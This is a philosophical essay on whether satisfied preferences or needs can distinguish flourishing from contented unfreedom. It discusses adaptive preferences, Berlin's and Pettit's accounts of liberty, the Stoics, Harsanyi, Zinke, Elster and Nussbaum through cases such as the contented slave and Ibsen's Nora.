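# Whether satisfied needs or preferences can tell flourishing from contented unfreedom

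## The question and the cases that test it

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself, as opposed to what is good for other people or good only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of donating to a development charity, which may be admirable and may help the recipients, though whether it benefits the giver is an open question. A person flourishes when their life goes well for them in this sense, whether or not they would say so.

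Many economists and philosophers have thought that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they prefer. Others start from needs, the things nobody can do without. Both ideas have difficulty with contented unfreedom, in which a person has what they want and lacks nothing on the usual list of needs, but other people control their options or have shaped what they want. Most people feel that something is missing from such a life. Can a theory of preferences or needs explain what is missing, or does the explanation require a separate idea of freedom?

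### Satisfaction, contentment, need, unfreedom

A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers it to be. On the standard view, as Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes it, the person need not know that they got what they wanted, or feel anything about it. A mother may want her son, who has emigrated, to be in good health. If he is, her preference is satisfied, even if his letters never arrive and she lies awake worrying.

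Contentment is a feeling, and people can have it without their preferences being satisfied. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, would give its user the experience of writing a great novel, or of anything else the user valued, with no hint that it was unreal. A user who wanted to write a novel would be delighted, but the preference would be unsatisfied because the user would not have written one.

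Everyday English uses "satisfied" for both of these and for a third thing, a person's favourable judgement of their life as a whole. Survey researchers call this judgement life satisfaction, and some philosophers have based a theory of well-being on it. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) discusses that theory alongside the better-known ones. Life satisfaction is separate from the other two senses. Someone could, for example, judge their life a success because they falsely believed their children were doing well.

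A categorical need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever their aims. A violinist needs a violin only because she wants to play, but she needs water whatever she wants to do, even if she stops feeling thirsty.

Unfreedom is harder to define. Roughly, a person is unfree when other people control what they can do, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to exercise that control. Berlin (1959), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, started from the ordinary idea that people are free to the degree that nobody interferes with them, whereas Philip Pettit holds that being subject to someone else's unchecked power makes a person less free even if nobody uses it.

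Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, following Derek Parfit. Hedonists hold that well-being is a balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Theories of need roughly belong in the last family because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reason for putting a good on the list might be that it meets a basic need. The same entry distinguishes the question of which things are good for a person from the question of what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both count pleasant experiences as good, the hedonist because they are pleasant and the desire theorist because people want them. Similarly, two people can agree that a slave is missing something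 but disagree about why.

### Three cases

**The contented slave.** Another person owns him. The owner happens to be kind, feeds him well, and gives him work he likes among people he likes. He wants the life he has. Asked whether he would rather leave, he says no and means it. (He is a philosopher's construction, and nobody should read him as a report on how enslaved people felt.)

**Nora** is Torvald Helmer's wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Pettit made her a standard example in his book *Just Freedom* (2014). In his account, as summarised in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, she can do more or less as she pleases, within the limits her society sets, but only because her husband lets her. According to Prospect's review of the book, Torvald has tremendous power over her and denies her nothing.

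This example simplifies the Nora of the play. Torvald has made her promise not to eat sweets, and she eats macaroons in secret and lies to him about it. Her friend Mrs Linde reminds her that a wife cannot borrow money without her husband's consent. When Torvald finds out that Nora has borrowed without his, he tells her that she may stay in the house but may not bring up the children. Her contentment is also doubtful, because in the first act she tells Mrs Linde that the past eight years have been happy, but in the last she tells Torvald that she was never happy, "only merry".

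The simplified version is the better test because it contains no interference or hidden misery. The husband could forbid anything but forbids nothing, and the wife likes her life. To get this case, one has to remove a lot from the story of Ibsen's own Nora.

**The underfed wife.** *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) takes this case from the philosopher Serene Khader. A woman in a very patriarchal society eats less than she needs to stay healthy so that her husband and children can have more. Food is plentiful, and they eat more than they need while she becomes malnourished. She values the sacrifice and defends it when questioned. She came to value it because her society heavily penalizes women who behave otherwise. Her preference is adaptive, meaning one that a person forms or lowers in response to restricted options.

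Unlike the slave and Nora, who lack nothing on a list of basic needs, she lacks food. A theorist of needs can therefore explain what is wrong with her life without mentioning freedom, but the slave and Nora remain hard cases for that theorist. Pettigrew also discusses a milder case, the figure Virginia Woolf called the Angel in the House. The Angel is not starved, but she takes the leg of the chicken and the seat in the draught, and she always prefers to go along with what others wish.

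### Three claims that cannot all be true

1. Well-being is the satisfaction of preferences (or of needs).
2. The contented unfree person is fully satisfied.
3. The contented unfree person does not flourish.

If the first two claims are true, the slave has everything that well-being consists of. His life then goes well for him, which is what flourishing means, so the third claim is false. At least one of the three claims must therefore be false, though any two are consistent.

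Heathwood describes two ways for a desire theorist to score a whole life. One is to add up the satisfactions and frustrations in it, with stronger desires counting for more. The other is to ask which whole life the person most wants to lead. On the adding-up method, a slave who had learned to want very little could have every preference satisfied and still have a low total, because there was so little to satisfy. Many real people who have lowered their hopes may be in that position. So for the puzzle to have its full force, the slave must want as much, and as strongly, as free people who flourish. The case allows this, since he can be passionate about his garden, his friends and his owner's horses.

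The first claim has considerable support. Heathwood quotes the economist John Harsanyi, for whom the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual "can only be his own wants and his own preferences", and Peter Railton, who thought that whatever is good for a person must connect with something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. It does seem odd to say that something benefits a person who would not care about it at all. Still, objective-list theorists reject the claim, and those who put autonomy on the list (governing one's life by values and choices that are one's own) can easily explain why the slave is badly off: all his preferences are satisfied, but well-being also depends on autonomy, which he lacks. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (Hausman 2012) also rejects the first claim, arguing that satisfying even informed and rational preferences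 does not constitute well-being. That argument allows that the slave is badly off but does not show that he is. Hedonists reject the first claim too, but because the slave enjoys his life, they will also have to reject the third.

Desire theorists who count only some preferences dispute the second claim. Some count only those a person would have with full information, an approach that *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* recently defended. Perhaps the slave would want to leave if he knew what it was like to come and go as he chose. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, instead distinguishes wanting something in the merely behavioural sense of being disposed to try to get it from being genuinely attracted to it. This distinction fits Ibsen's Nora fairly well. Looking back, she tells Torvald that she either took on his tastes or pretended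 to, and that she isn't sure which. Where she pretended, she got what she acted as if she wanted, but a theorist who counts only genuine attraction can call her unsatisfied. The theorist can argue the same about the underfed wife, who on Pettigrew's description eats less than she would like. Similarly, a needs theorist can argue that freedom is itself a need, so the slave's needs are not all met.

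That strategy probably can't handle every case, because whoever sets up the case can keep removing the leftover wants. Pettigrew imagines a system perfectly designed to pressure people into forming exactly the preferences it will then satisfy (Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is a famous fictional parallel). If Nora really did come to share her husband's tastes, she has no suppressed preference left to find.

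That leaves the third claim, which some desire theorists do reject. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the view that satisfying a person's actual desires is what makes their life go well. Critics of this view point to desires that seem bad to satisfy, including poorly cultivated and artificially aroused ones. He replies that such desires either are not really defective or are defective in a way that the theory allows for. An example from his *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* illustrates the second half of this reply. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. Heathwood argues that eating it is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate many of his other desires. The same reasoning applies to the underfed wife, since malnutrition will get in the way of much else that she wants.

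But Nora and the slave have no allergy, and nothing else in their cases later frustrates their other desires, so a theorist of this kind has to accept that, as described, they flourish. This is less outrageous than it sounds, because judging that a life is good for the slave does not settle what anyone may do to him. Slavery can gravely wrong a person without making his life worse, and people who endorse the third claim may be sensing that wrong and mistaking it for a harm. It is much less clear that this explains the reaction away. Many people choosing a life for their own child would prefer a free life to the slave's even if the two were equally pleasant, and that looks like a judgement about what is good for the child.

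### What flourishing consists in, and what reveals it

The first claim is about what well-being is. A weaker claim is that satisfied preferences are a good sign of well-being, as a normal temperature is a good sign of health. The economist A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, relied on the weaker claim. He thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and he used people's desires, expressed in money, as an indirect gauge. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took preference satisfaction to be welfare itself.

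Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject that step. People sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false, and they often prefer things for reasons other than self-interest, so welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction. They think preferences can still be good, if fallible, evidence of welfare, and that this is enough to defend much of what welfare economists do. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that the defence is not yet complete. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), Hausman concludes that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of what will benefit people.

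Measures of satisfaction are poor evidence about contented unfreedom. They can detect unfreedom only through the frustration it causes, and it causes the contented slave none. They might identify most unfree people, who are presumably not content, and still miss everyone who is both unfree and content.

Even if the first claim is true and flourishing consists in satisfaction, we can misread people's preferences, because we usually have to infer them from what people choose or say. In the first act of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald asks Nora what she would like for Christmas. She says she doesn't want anything, then asks for money. She is hiding from him a loan of two hundred and fifty pounds, which she took out to pay for the journey that saved his life. Whether he reads her wishes correctly has no bearing on whether the first claim is true. Economists who use questionnaires and engineers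 who train AI systems on people's choices face the same gap between preferences and the evidence for them.

Suppose an account says that the slave does not flourish but an equally satisfied free person does. To test whether satisfaction separates the two, or a requirement of freedom that the theorist has added, we can compare the slave with a free gardener who has the same tastes, does the same work and takes the same pleasure in it. One theorist might argue that the slave would want the gardener's position if he understood it. A hypothetical preference then separates the two men, and freedom matters because the slave would want it. If he still wouldn't want it, the two men come out equally well off. Another theorist might argue that the slave's preferences don't count because he formed them under an owner's power. That is a requirement of freedom, and satisfaction contributes nothing to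 the verdict, since the two men want the same things and get them to the same degree. The second theorist may well be right, but then freedom matters to well-being for a reason other than satisfaction.

The case of the underfed wife needs adjusting, because any account that includes bodily needs can distinguish her from a well-fed woman by her hunger alone. The test is whether the theorist still finds something wrong with her life once she has enough to eat but her society and her deference are unchanged.

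## Whether a contented person can be unfree

The puzzle depends on the slave and Nora being unfree. Someone could object that a free person is one who does what they want. The slave and Nora do what they want, so on this view they are free, and there is nothing about their lives to explain.

Whether the objection works depends on what freedom is, and philosophers have defended at least three relevant definitions. Freedom as non-frustration means that nobody stops a person from doing what they want. Freedom as non-interference means that nobody stops them from doing things, whether or not they want to do them. Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has unchecked power to stop them, whether or not anyone uses it. Danaher (2013), in *Freedom*, associates non-frustration with Thomas Hobbes, non-interference with Isaiah Berlin and non-domination with Philip Pettit.

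### The prisoner who stops wanting to leave

Berlin did not at first distinguish non-frustration from non-interference. "Negative liberty" is his name for the area in which other people leave a person alone. His 1958 lecture defined that area by what the person desires, so an obstacle to something they had no wish to do did not reduce their freedom. He withdrew this definition in his introduction to the 1969 reprint. The reprinted lecture defines political liberty as the area within which a man "can act unobstructed by others", whatever he happens to want. It still has traces of the older view, such as Berlin's statement soon after this definition that the test of oppression is the part other people play in frustrating one's wishes.

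Berlin changed his mind because a person can end a frustration either by satisfying the desire or by giving it up. Hiruta (2014), in *The Meaning and Value of Freedom*, gives the example of a would-be writer who can't finish his novel. He can stop being frustrated by getting the book published or by giving up his ambition to write. If freedom were the absence of frustration, a slave could become free by giving up his desires, and his owner could free him by getting rid of them. The reprinted lecture uses the same point against John Stuart Mill, who in effect defined liberty as the ability to do what one wishes. Berlin argues that, on that definition, a tyrant who conditions his subjects to embrace the life he has invented for them has liberated them.

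Berlin liked to picture a person's options as doors, and an example shows what the revision changed. Ruth lives in a house with five doors, which lead to the library, the garden, the workshop, the chapel and the street. She wants to be able to use all five. A caretaker then locks the last three, and over the next few years she loses interest in them. The number of locked doors she wants to use rises from zero to three and falls back to zero, but the total number of locked doors stays at three. It would therefore be odd to say that she had regained her freedom.

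Pettit turned this thought into what he calls the adaptation argument. Applied to a prisoner, it has six steps:

1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as nobody frustrates the option they actually want.
2. A prisoner who wants to leave, and can't, is then unfree in the choice between leaving and staying.
3. If he came to prefer staying, nobody would be frustrating what he wants, so he would be free in that choice.
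4. He can therefore make himself free just by changing his preference, while the gates stay locked.
5. But nobody becomes free just by adapting to confinement.
6. So the supposition is false.

The first four steps are hard to fault, so a defender of non-frustration has to reject the fifth, as some philosophers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) cites John Macmurray as accepting that people can become freer by desiring less, which implies that the contented slave is free. This seems to me hard to accept, because the warden might use drugs or years of persuasion to make any change to the prisoner's preferences that the prisoner could make himself, and a prison that did this well enough would have no unfree inmates.

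According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most liberals instead define a free person as one whom nobody prevents from doing whatever they *might* want to do. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, say liberals generally hold that a person's desire to do something is irrelevant to whether they are free to do it.

Desires can still matter when someone asks *how much* freedom a person has. Most people would say that Ruth loses more when the caretaker locks the street door than when he locks a broom cupboard. But if her own plans determine how much each door matters, her loss shrinks as she loses interest in the three locked doors, even though they stay locked. One could avoid this by counting all doors equally, or by weighting them according to what people in general care about. Either way, she is unfree to go into the street, and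 that is enough to answer the objector.

### The wife who keeps her husband sweet

On Berlin's account, only other people can make someone unfree. A man who can't jump ten feet in the air, or can't follow the darker pages of Hegel, lacks an ability, but nobody has taken freedom from him. Hiruta explains that interference need not be physical, since a credible threat can also close off an option. The underfed wife is unfree on this definition because the penalties for not deferring close off that option, whether or not she wants to take it.

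Whether anyone interferes with the contented slave depends on what would happen if he walked through the gate, which the case doesn't specify. If his owner would send men to bring him back, the gate might as well be locked, and he is unfree even if he never tries to leave. If his owner would let him go, interference is harder to find. Berlin accepts a similar result for whole countries. A liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty, because negative liberty concerns how far other people control a person's life, not who controls it.

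Pettit thinks that Berlin, having seen what was wrong with non-frustration, should have seen that non-interference has a similar fault. His illustration, as Danaher reports it, comes from Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. The wives she described could act only with their husbands' permission, and some of them got it by charm. Pettit's ingratiation argument has the same shape as the adaptation argument:

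1. Suppose that a person is free in a choice as long as nobody would obstruct any of the options, whichever one the person wanted.
2. A wife whose husband can stop her going out, and is inclined to, is then unfree in the choice between going out and staying in.
3. If she flattered him until he was happy to let her do either, nobody would obstruct either option, so she would be free in that choice, although he would be as powerful as before.
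4. She can therefore make herself free just by keeping him sweet.
5. But nobody becomes free just by ingratiating themselves with someone who has power over them.
6. So the supposition is false.

Pettit concludes that freedom requires the absence of domination. If the caretaker in Ruth's house unlocks the three doors because he has grown fond of her, she remains unfree until he gives up the keys or someone can stop him using them as he likes.

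The fifth step is less secure here than in the adaptation argument. Danaher finds the supposed absurdity less compelling, and he discusses an example of Pettit's that shows why. Someone who charms a friend into taking them on a weekend hike has gained an option by ingratiation, but nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Pettit's explanation is that the hiker needs the friend's good will only for the hike, whereas law and custom make the wife need her husband's good will for almost everything she does. That seems to be the difference between the two cases, but a defender of non-interference can accept it and try to explain in terms of interference why such wide dependence is bad for freedom.

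### How likely the interference is

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have tried to give that explanation by denying the third step, the claim that the wife who has charmed her husband is as free as anyone else. Their reply has two parts.

People want to combine actions, and blocking a combination reduces freedom even when each action is available separately. Suppose Ruth can use any of five doors if she is polite to the caretaker, but none if she is rude. Of the ten combinations of door and manner, five are closed to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who reach their goals only by "bowing and scraping" are less free than people who can reach them unconditionally.

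The other part, as *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* reports it, is that how free someone is now depends partly on how likely other people are to interfere with them later. If there is a one in ten chance each year that the caretaker will turn against Ruth and lock the doors, the chance that the doors will stay open for ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A woman in a house with no caretaker is less likely to be locked in, so on this view she is freer than Ruth today. Carter and Kramer can therefore say that charming a powerful man makes someone freer than she was, but not as free as a person who doesn't need to charm him.

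Carter and Kramer's account handles Wollstonecraft's wives well, but the simplified Nora less well. Suppose her husband would go on denying her nothing even if she were rude to him every morning. No combination of actions is then closed to her, and the probability that he will interfere is close to zero. Carter and Kramer have to say she is almost as free, as far as her husband is concerned, as a woman with no husband. Pettit says she is unfree because her husband *could* stop her, however unlikely he is to do so.

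I doubt that either side can persuade the other about this case. In real marriages the two views will usually agree, since husbands with that much power are seldom so reliable. The power also affects how other people behave. An employer may hesitate to offer a wife a job if her husband could make her leave it, and Carter and Kramer can count that loss just as Pettit can.

The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends non-interference differently, arguing that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. This is plausible for slavery. A legal system that treats a man as property stops him from signing a contract or hiring himself out, however kind his owner is, and it stops him now, not just with some probability later. The contented slave is then unfree on Berlin's definition even if his owner would let him walk away, unless that would also make him legally free.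 The argument may also cover a wife in Nora's position, who cannot legally borrow without her husband's consent.

Pettit's own definition has difficulties. If the possibility of interference makes people unfree, then almost everyone is unfree to walk down the street, since a stranger could stab them. Republicans, the philosophers who define freedom as non-domination, answer that freedom requires only that no one can interfere *with impunity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a stabber acts with impunity if the authorities prosecute 70 percent of stabbings. Even if they prosecute all of them, some people will still get stabbed.

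Ingham and Lovett (2019) give a more recent republican answer, proposing that some powers are ignorable. A husband's power over his wife is ignorable if the news that he would never use it would make no practical difference to anyone. In a traditional patriarchal society, such news might lead an employer to offer his wife a job, so his power is not ignorable and she is dominated. In San Francisco, where people already expect husbands not to interfere, the news would change nothing, so his wife is free.

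Jafarov and Huseynli (2022) object that this test only asks whether interference is unlikely enough to disregard, which would mean that republicans are relying on probabilities after all. They also give a counterexample. A husband has complete power to keep his wife at home, but she is terminally ill and deeply depressed, she has no desire to go out, and everyone knows it. Nobody would behave differently on learning that he would never stop her, so his power is ignorable, yet he still dominates her. The example bears on the present question because his power is ignorable only because she has no desire to go out. If the test were right, she could escape domination by losing that desire, which is what the adaptation argument was supposed to rule out. Lovett and Ingham have replied, and the debate continues.

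*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) raises a related worry, arguing that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. One way out is for Pettit to concede that domination does not limit a person's freedom when the person regards it as consistent with their own best interests. He can hardly want to say that, since the contented slave could regard his owner's power this way.

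The June 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats it as unsettled whether non-domination is a separate kind of freedom or just a good way of securing non-interference. This dispute makes little difference to the objection that satisfied people must be free, because both sides allow that a person can be unfree without wanting anything they can't have.

### The Stoic reply

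The Stoics would challenge that point of agreement. Epictetus, a Stoic teacher who had been a slave, held that no one can thwart a person who wants only what is in their own power.

A tyrant controls people by threatening what they care about, such as their property, their liberty or their families. If a man no longer cares about any of these, Berlin says in setting out the view, the tyrant "cannot bend me to his will". The tyrant can still lock him up but can no longer make him do anything. It seems reasonable to call this independence a kind of freedom, and a nervous courtier with a large estate lacks it.

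Berlin called this a retreat to the inner citadel and thought it a mistake to describe it as gaining freedom. He compared the Stoic to a man with a wounded leg who cures the pain by cutting off the leg. Someone who escapes an enemy by locking himself indoors may be freer than if the enemy had caught him, but he is not freer than if he had beaten the enemy. If he keeps shrinking the space he lives in, he will eventually suffocate, and only death would protect him completely from being hurt. Berlin called the doctrine a sublime form of sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach aren't worth having. Jon Elster took the title of his book on adaptive preferences from the same fable. Berlin also observed that Stoicism grew up after the Greek democracies had lost their independence to Macedon, when people could do little about public affairs. That might explain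 the doctrine's appeal, but it does not show that the doctrine is false.

The comparison with the wounded leg is a little unfair to the Stoics, who held that wealth and position were never really good for anyone, and so did not think they had given up something as useful as a leg. Berlin's objection works better if we ask what a person is free from and what they are free to do. Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom includes both of these, along with the person whose freedom it is. Epictetus, as a slave, could have been free from fear, and so free to keep to his own judgement, while also being unfree to leave his master's house. A Stoic may add that only the first kind of freedom is worth having, but that is a claim about what is valuable, and Epictetus would still be unfree to leave.

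In any case, the Stoic argument does not show that the contented slave is free. His owner could take away his garden, his friends or the horses, and the more he loves them, the more easily his owner can control him. A Stoic would think him badly enslaved, perhaps more so than a miserable slave who has stopped caring about anything on the estate. Ruth is in the same position while she still wants to use the library and the garden, because the caretaker can threaten to lock those too. The Stoic sage is free, if he is, because he has given up wanting everything that other people control, whereas Ruth and the slave have given up wanting only what they can't get.

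### Being one's own master

Berlin treated the Stoic ideal as one version of what he called positive liberty, which concerns who or what is in charge of a person's life. Negative liberty concerns how much other people leave the person free to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. She has plenty of negative liberty, because nobody is stopping her from going another way. But she seems unfree in the positive sense, because she is making the turns out of desperation for cigarettes and will probably miss a train to an appointment that matters to her as a result.

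The driver at least knows that something is wrong, since she wishes she did not have the craving. John Christman thinks that someone could lack positive liberty and be perfectly content, because positive liberty depends on how people came to have their desires. His example is a Muslim woman who says that she endorses the fundamentalist doctrines of her family and community. She is unfree if her desire to conform is the result of indoctrination, manipulation or deceit, but free if she knew of other reasonable options that were really available to her and weighed them rationally, even though she wants the same things in both cases. On this account, a person with every door open and no caretaker could still be unfree because of what other people had done to her desires.

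Berlin distrusted positive liberty because of what rulers had done with it. Someone who believes that people have a "real" self, with better desires than the ones they express, can force them to do as he thinks best and tell them he is setting them free. Berlin did not deny that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he called the further claim that they had really chosen it themselves a "monstrous impersonation". Christman's account avoids this, because it does not specify what the woman ought to want, and forcing her to live differently would not make her any freer. It may be difficult to apply, though, since everyone gets their values partly from the people around them, and someone has to decide which of those influences were oppressive.

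Anyone who holds that satisfied people are always free must accept that a warden could free his prisoners by changing their wishes. People can be unfree without feeling it. Whether this also makes them worse off is a separate question. It may not, and Berlin allowed that people who learn to want only what they can get may be happier for it.

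## Satisfying the preferences people have

According to the actual-preference theory of well-being, a person is well off to the extent that the preferences they actually have are satisfied. Its defenders generally count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of a skier who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going there on holiday. If she has to cancel the trip and it then snows, the snow does her no good.

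### The person's own wants as the final test

Harsanyi used the term "preference autonomy" for the principle that a person's own wants settle what is good for them. He argued for it mainly by eliminating the alternatives, in an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He thought hedonists relied on an outdated psychology. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and someone trying to solve a problem may care more about the solution than about how it will feel to find it. G. E. Moore had proposed that the good consists of worthwhile states of mind, such as those involved in philosophy or friendship. Harsanyi replied that people obviously want other things too, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove they shouldn't.

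That argument is rather quick, and Heathwood argues more carefully. Most people would agree that getting what one wants is one good thing. The theorist supposes it is the only one and looks for counterexamples. Knowledge and friendship seem good for everybody, but almost everybody wants them. If someone really has no interest in friendship, it isn't obvious that having friends would benefit him.

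The principle also gives some protection against paternalism. Parents, husbands and governments who override people's wishes often claim to know what is good for them. Harsanyi accepted that a man can want something that is bad for him, but he thought this could only mean that it conflicts with the man's own preferences at some deeper level. A doctor can tell a smoker that cigarettes may stop him seeing his grandchildren grow up, if he wants to see that. She can't tell him that a long life would be good for him even if he doesn't care about one. (Harsanyi himself counted the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned carefully, which gives the doctor a little more room.)

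Harsanyi measured how strongly people want things by the risks they take to get them. If a man pays $5 for a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, the prize must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as the stake, although it is only 200 times as much money. A person who risked their life to escape a despotic government and go to university must have wanted an education very badly, and Harsanyi thought that society should give such a desire high priority. The contented slave wouldn't risk a penny to leave the estate, so by this measure leaving is worth nothing to him.

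Harsanyi left room for freedom. He objected to moral codes that would regulate every minute of people's lives, and proposed adding an amount V to the value of an outcome for the free choice that led to it. If the best available action would produce 100 units of utility, a person may choose one that produces 90, as long as V is at least 10. But Harsanyi included V because people like to choose for themselves, so V would presumably be zero for someone who doesn't care about choosing.

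### Two ways to satisfy a preference

Harsanyi's principle protects people from anyone who would ignore their preferences, but it is less clear that it protects them from someone who would change those preferences. According to Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, one can satisfy a preference by changing either the facts or the preference so that the two match. If Ann has a banana but would prefer an apple, one could give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, one could feed him or make him want to die. Someone who thinks that only the amount of satisfaction matters has no reason, so far, to favour feeding Ben.

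Changing people's preferences is sometimes reasonable. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents would do better to interest her in painting or sport. Similarly, if one partner wants a honeymoon by the sea, the other wants the mountains, and they can afford only one trip, one of them has to change their preference before both can be satisfied.

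For example, suppose the strengths of Ruth's desires to use the five doors of her house always add up to 20. Her score is the total strength of the desires she can satisfy minus the total strength of those she can't, so it can't exceed 20. The caretaker first locks the doors to the workshop, the chapel and the street, and in the sixth year he also locks the door to the garden.

| | Library | Garden | Workshop | Chapel | Street | Doors open | Score |
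|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any door is locked | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Just after he locks three | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | −8 |
| Year five | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Year ten | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |

Between the second row and the last, Ruth's score rises by 28 points, to the maximum, while the number of open doors falls from two to one. The caretaker could have produced the same rise on the first day by unlocking three doors. On the actual-preference theory, Ruth is as well off in year ten, with one room and a passion for books, as she was when she could go anywhere. Because the total stays at 20, she hasn't just stopped wanting things, which would have left her with a low score.

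A defender of the theory can correctly point out that the caretaker harmed Ruth during her years of frustration, but a faster method would avoid that harm. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives them the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the machine is used on Ann and the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will come to want very much for it to be even.

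Someone might object that people also have preferences about their preferences. Ruth, for instance, might want to go on wanting the street. Zinke replies that the machine can change those preferences first, from the highest level down, so it never violates a preference the person still has.

Most people would not want to be plugged into this machine. Zinke considers a rule that would explain why: satisfy the preferences people already have, and change them only if that is impossible. The rule has sensible implications for the pop star and the machine. But if satisfaction is all that matters, there seems to be no reason to put existing preferences first. Zinke suspects that any good reason would depend on a person's autonomy, or on their being the author of their own preferences, and such values do not fit naturally into preference utilitarianism.

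### The fox and the grapes

The caretaker locked doors but did nothing directly to Ruth's mind. Jon Elster's essay "Sour Grapes", in Sen and Williams's collection, is about how preferences change in this way without anyone intending it. If only preferences count, the fox in the fable loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him by saying he doesn't want them.

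Elster's explanation is that wanting many things one can't have is very hard to live with. People have a drive to reduce this kind of tension, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and the drive can lead them, without noticing, to think less of what is out of reach.

Deliberate character planning can have a similar result. A Stoic or a Buddhist notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what he wants. Elster thinks that people who adapt without meaning to tend to belittle what they can't have, whereas planners try to appreciate what they do have. A man in a mediocre marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Unplanned adaptation also tends to go too far, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. Unlike Berlin, Elster is willing to call the successful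 planner free, because the planner's wants are still his own. He admits, though, that he cannot say in general what makes a want a person's own.

Learning can change preferences too. Elster takes from Amartya Sen the case of a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but might come to prefer it once he was there. His preference might change because he learned what city life is like, or just because he got used to it. Moving him back to the country could show which. If he soon prefers the country again, his preferences are probably just following his situation, but if he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something. The test is imperfect because an addiction can also be irreversible.

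Elster calls it precommitment when a person's preferences lead them to restrict their own options. Some couples, for example, marry partly so that they can't leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, the restriction comes first and produces the preference. Precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a couple who married for this reason may eventually stay in love only because leaving would be so difficult.

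Elster also distinguishes adaptation from manipulation. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he doubts that rulers can deliberately make their subjects content. The subjects' contentment suits the rulers, but the subjects adapt because they themselves would find the frustration unbearable. The slave's owner therefore needn't have done anything to make him content.

Elster tentatively suggested a way to detect adaptation. A change in someone's options may make them indifferent between two things they used to rank, but it should not reverse the ranking. He imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard but, once in the camp, comes to prefer being a guard even to being a free civilian. Ruth fails this test because her ranking reversed. She used to prefer the street to the library by 8 to 3, and in year five she prefers the library by 9 to 1. A Stoic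 in her position might at most have come to like the two equally.

The test seems too strict, since someone who discovers that they enjoy reading more than walking has also reversed a ranking. To find out whether Ruth had made such a discovery, somebody would have to unlock the street door and see whether she wanted to go out again. Elster argues that if someone wants to do something and knows they are free not to, necessity can't be what made them want it. If the slave had always known that he could leave for good, his wish to stay would not be a case of sour grapes.

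### Nussbaum's objection and Baber's reply

Sen and Martha Nussbaum concluded that satisfying such preferences is no sign of a good life. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams observed that a person under a severely oppressive regime "may not have the courage to desire freedom", or may have too little experience to desire it. They thought freedom could still be valuable to such a person.

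They also considered a compromise in which something has to be desired to be valuable, but its value doesn't depend on how strongly anyone desires it. A prisoner's freedom could then be very valuable while he had even the faintest wish for it, and worthless once he lost that wish. It would be strange to believe this about Ruth, whose desire for the street falls from 8 to 1 and then to 0.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, or real opportunities, that every government should secure, and acknowledges that the list includes many things women have not wanted for themselves. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that two people in the same circumstances can judge their lives very differently because one is happy with less. A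 government that based its help on satisfaction would do more for the demanding person, even if both were equally poor.

Nussbaum's chapter on preferences in *Women and Human Development* opens by quoting Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made films. She said that seeing her at work gave other self-employed women the confidence to do things that had at first seemed impossible. If so, what those women wanted before probably depended on what they thought women like them could do. Nussbaum doubts that anyone who took such preferences at face value could radically criticize unjust institutions, because the people living under them might want nothing else.

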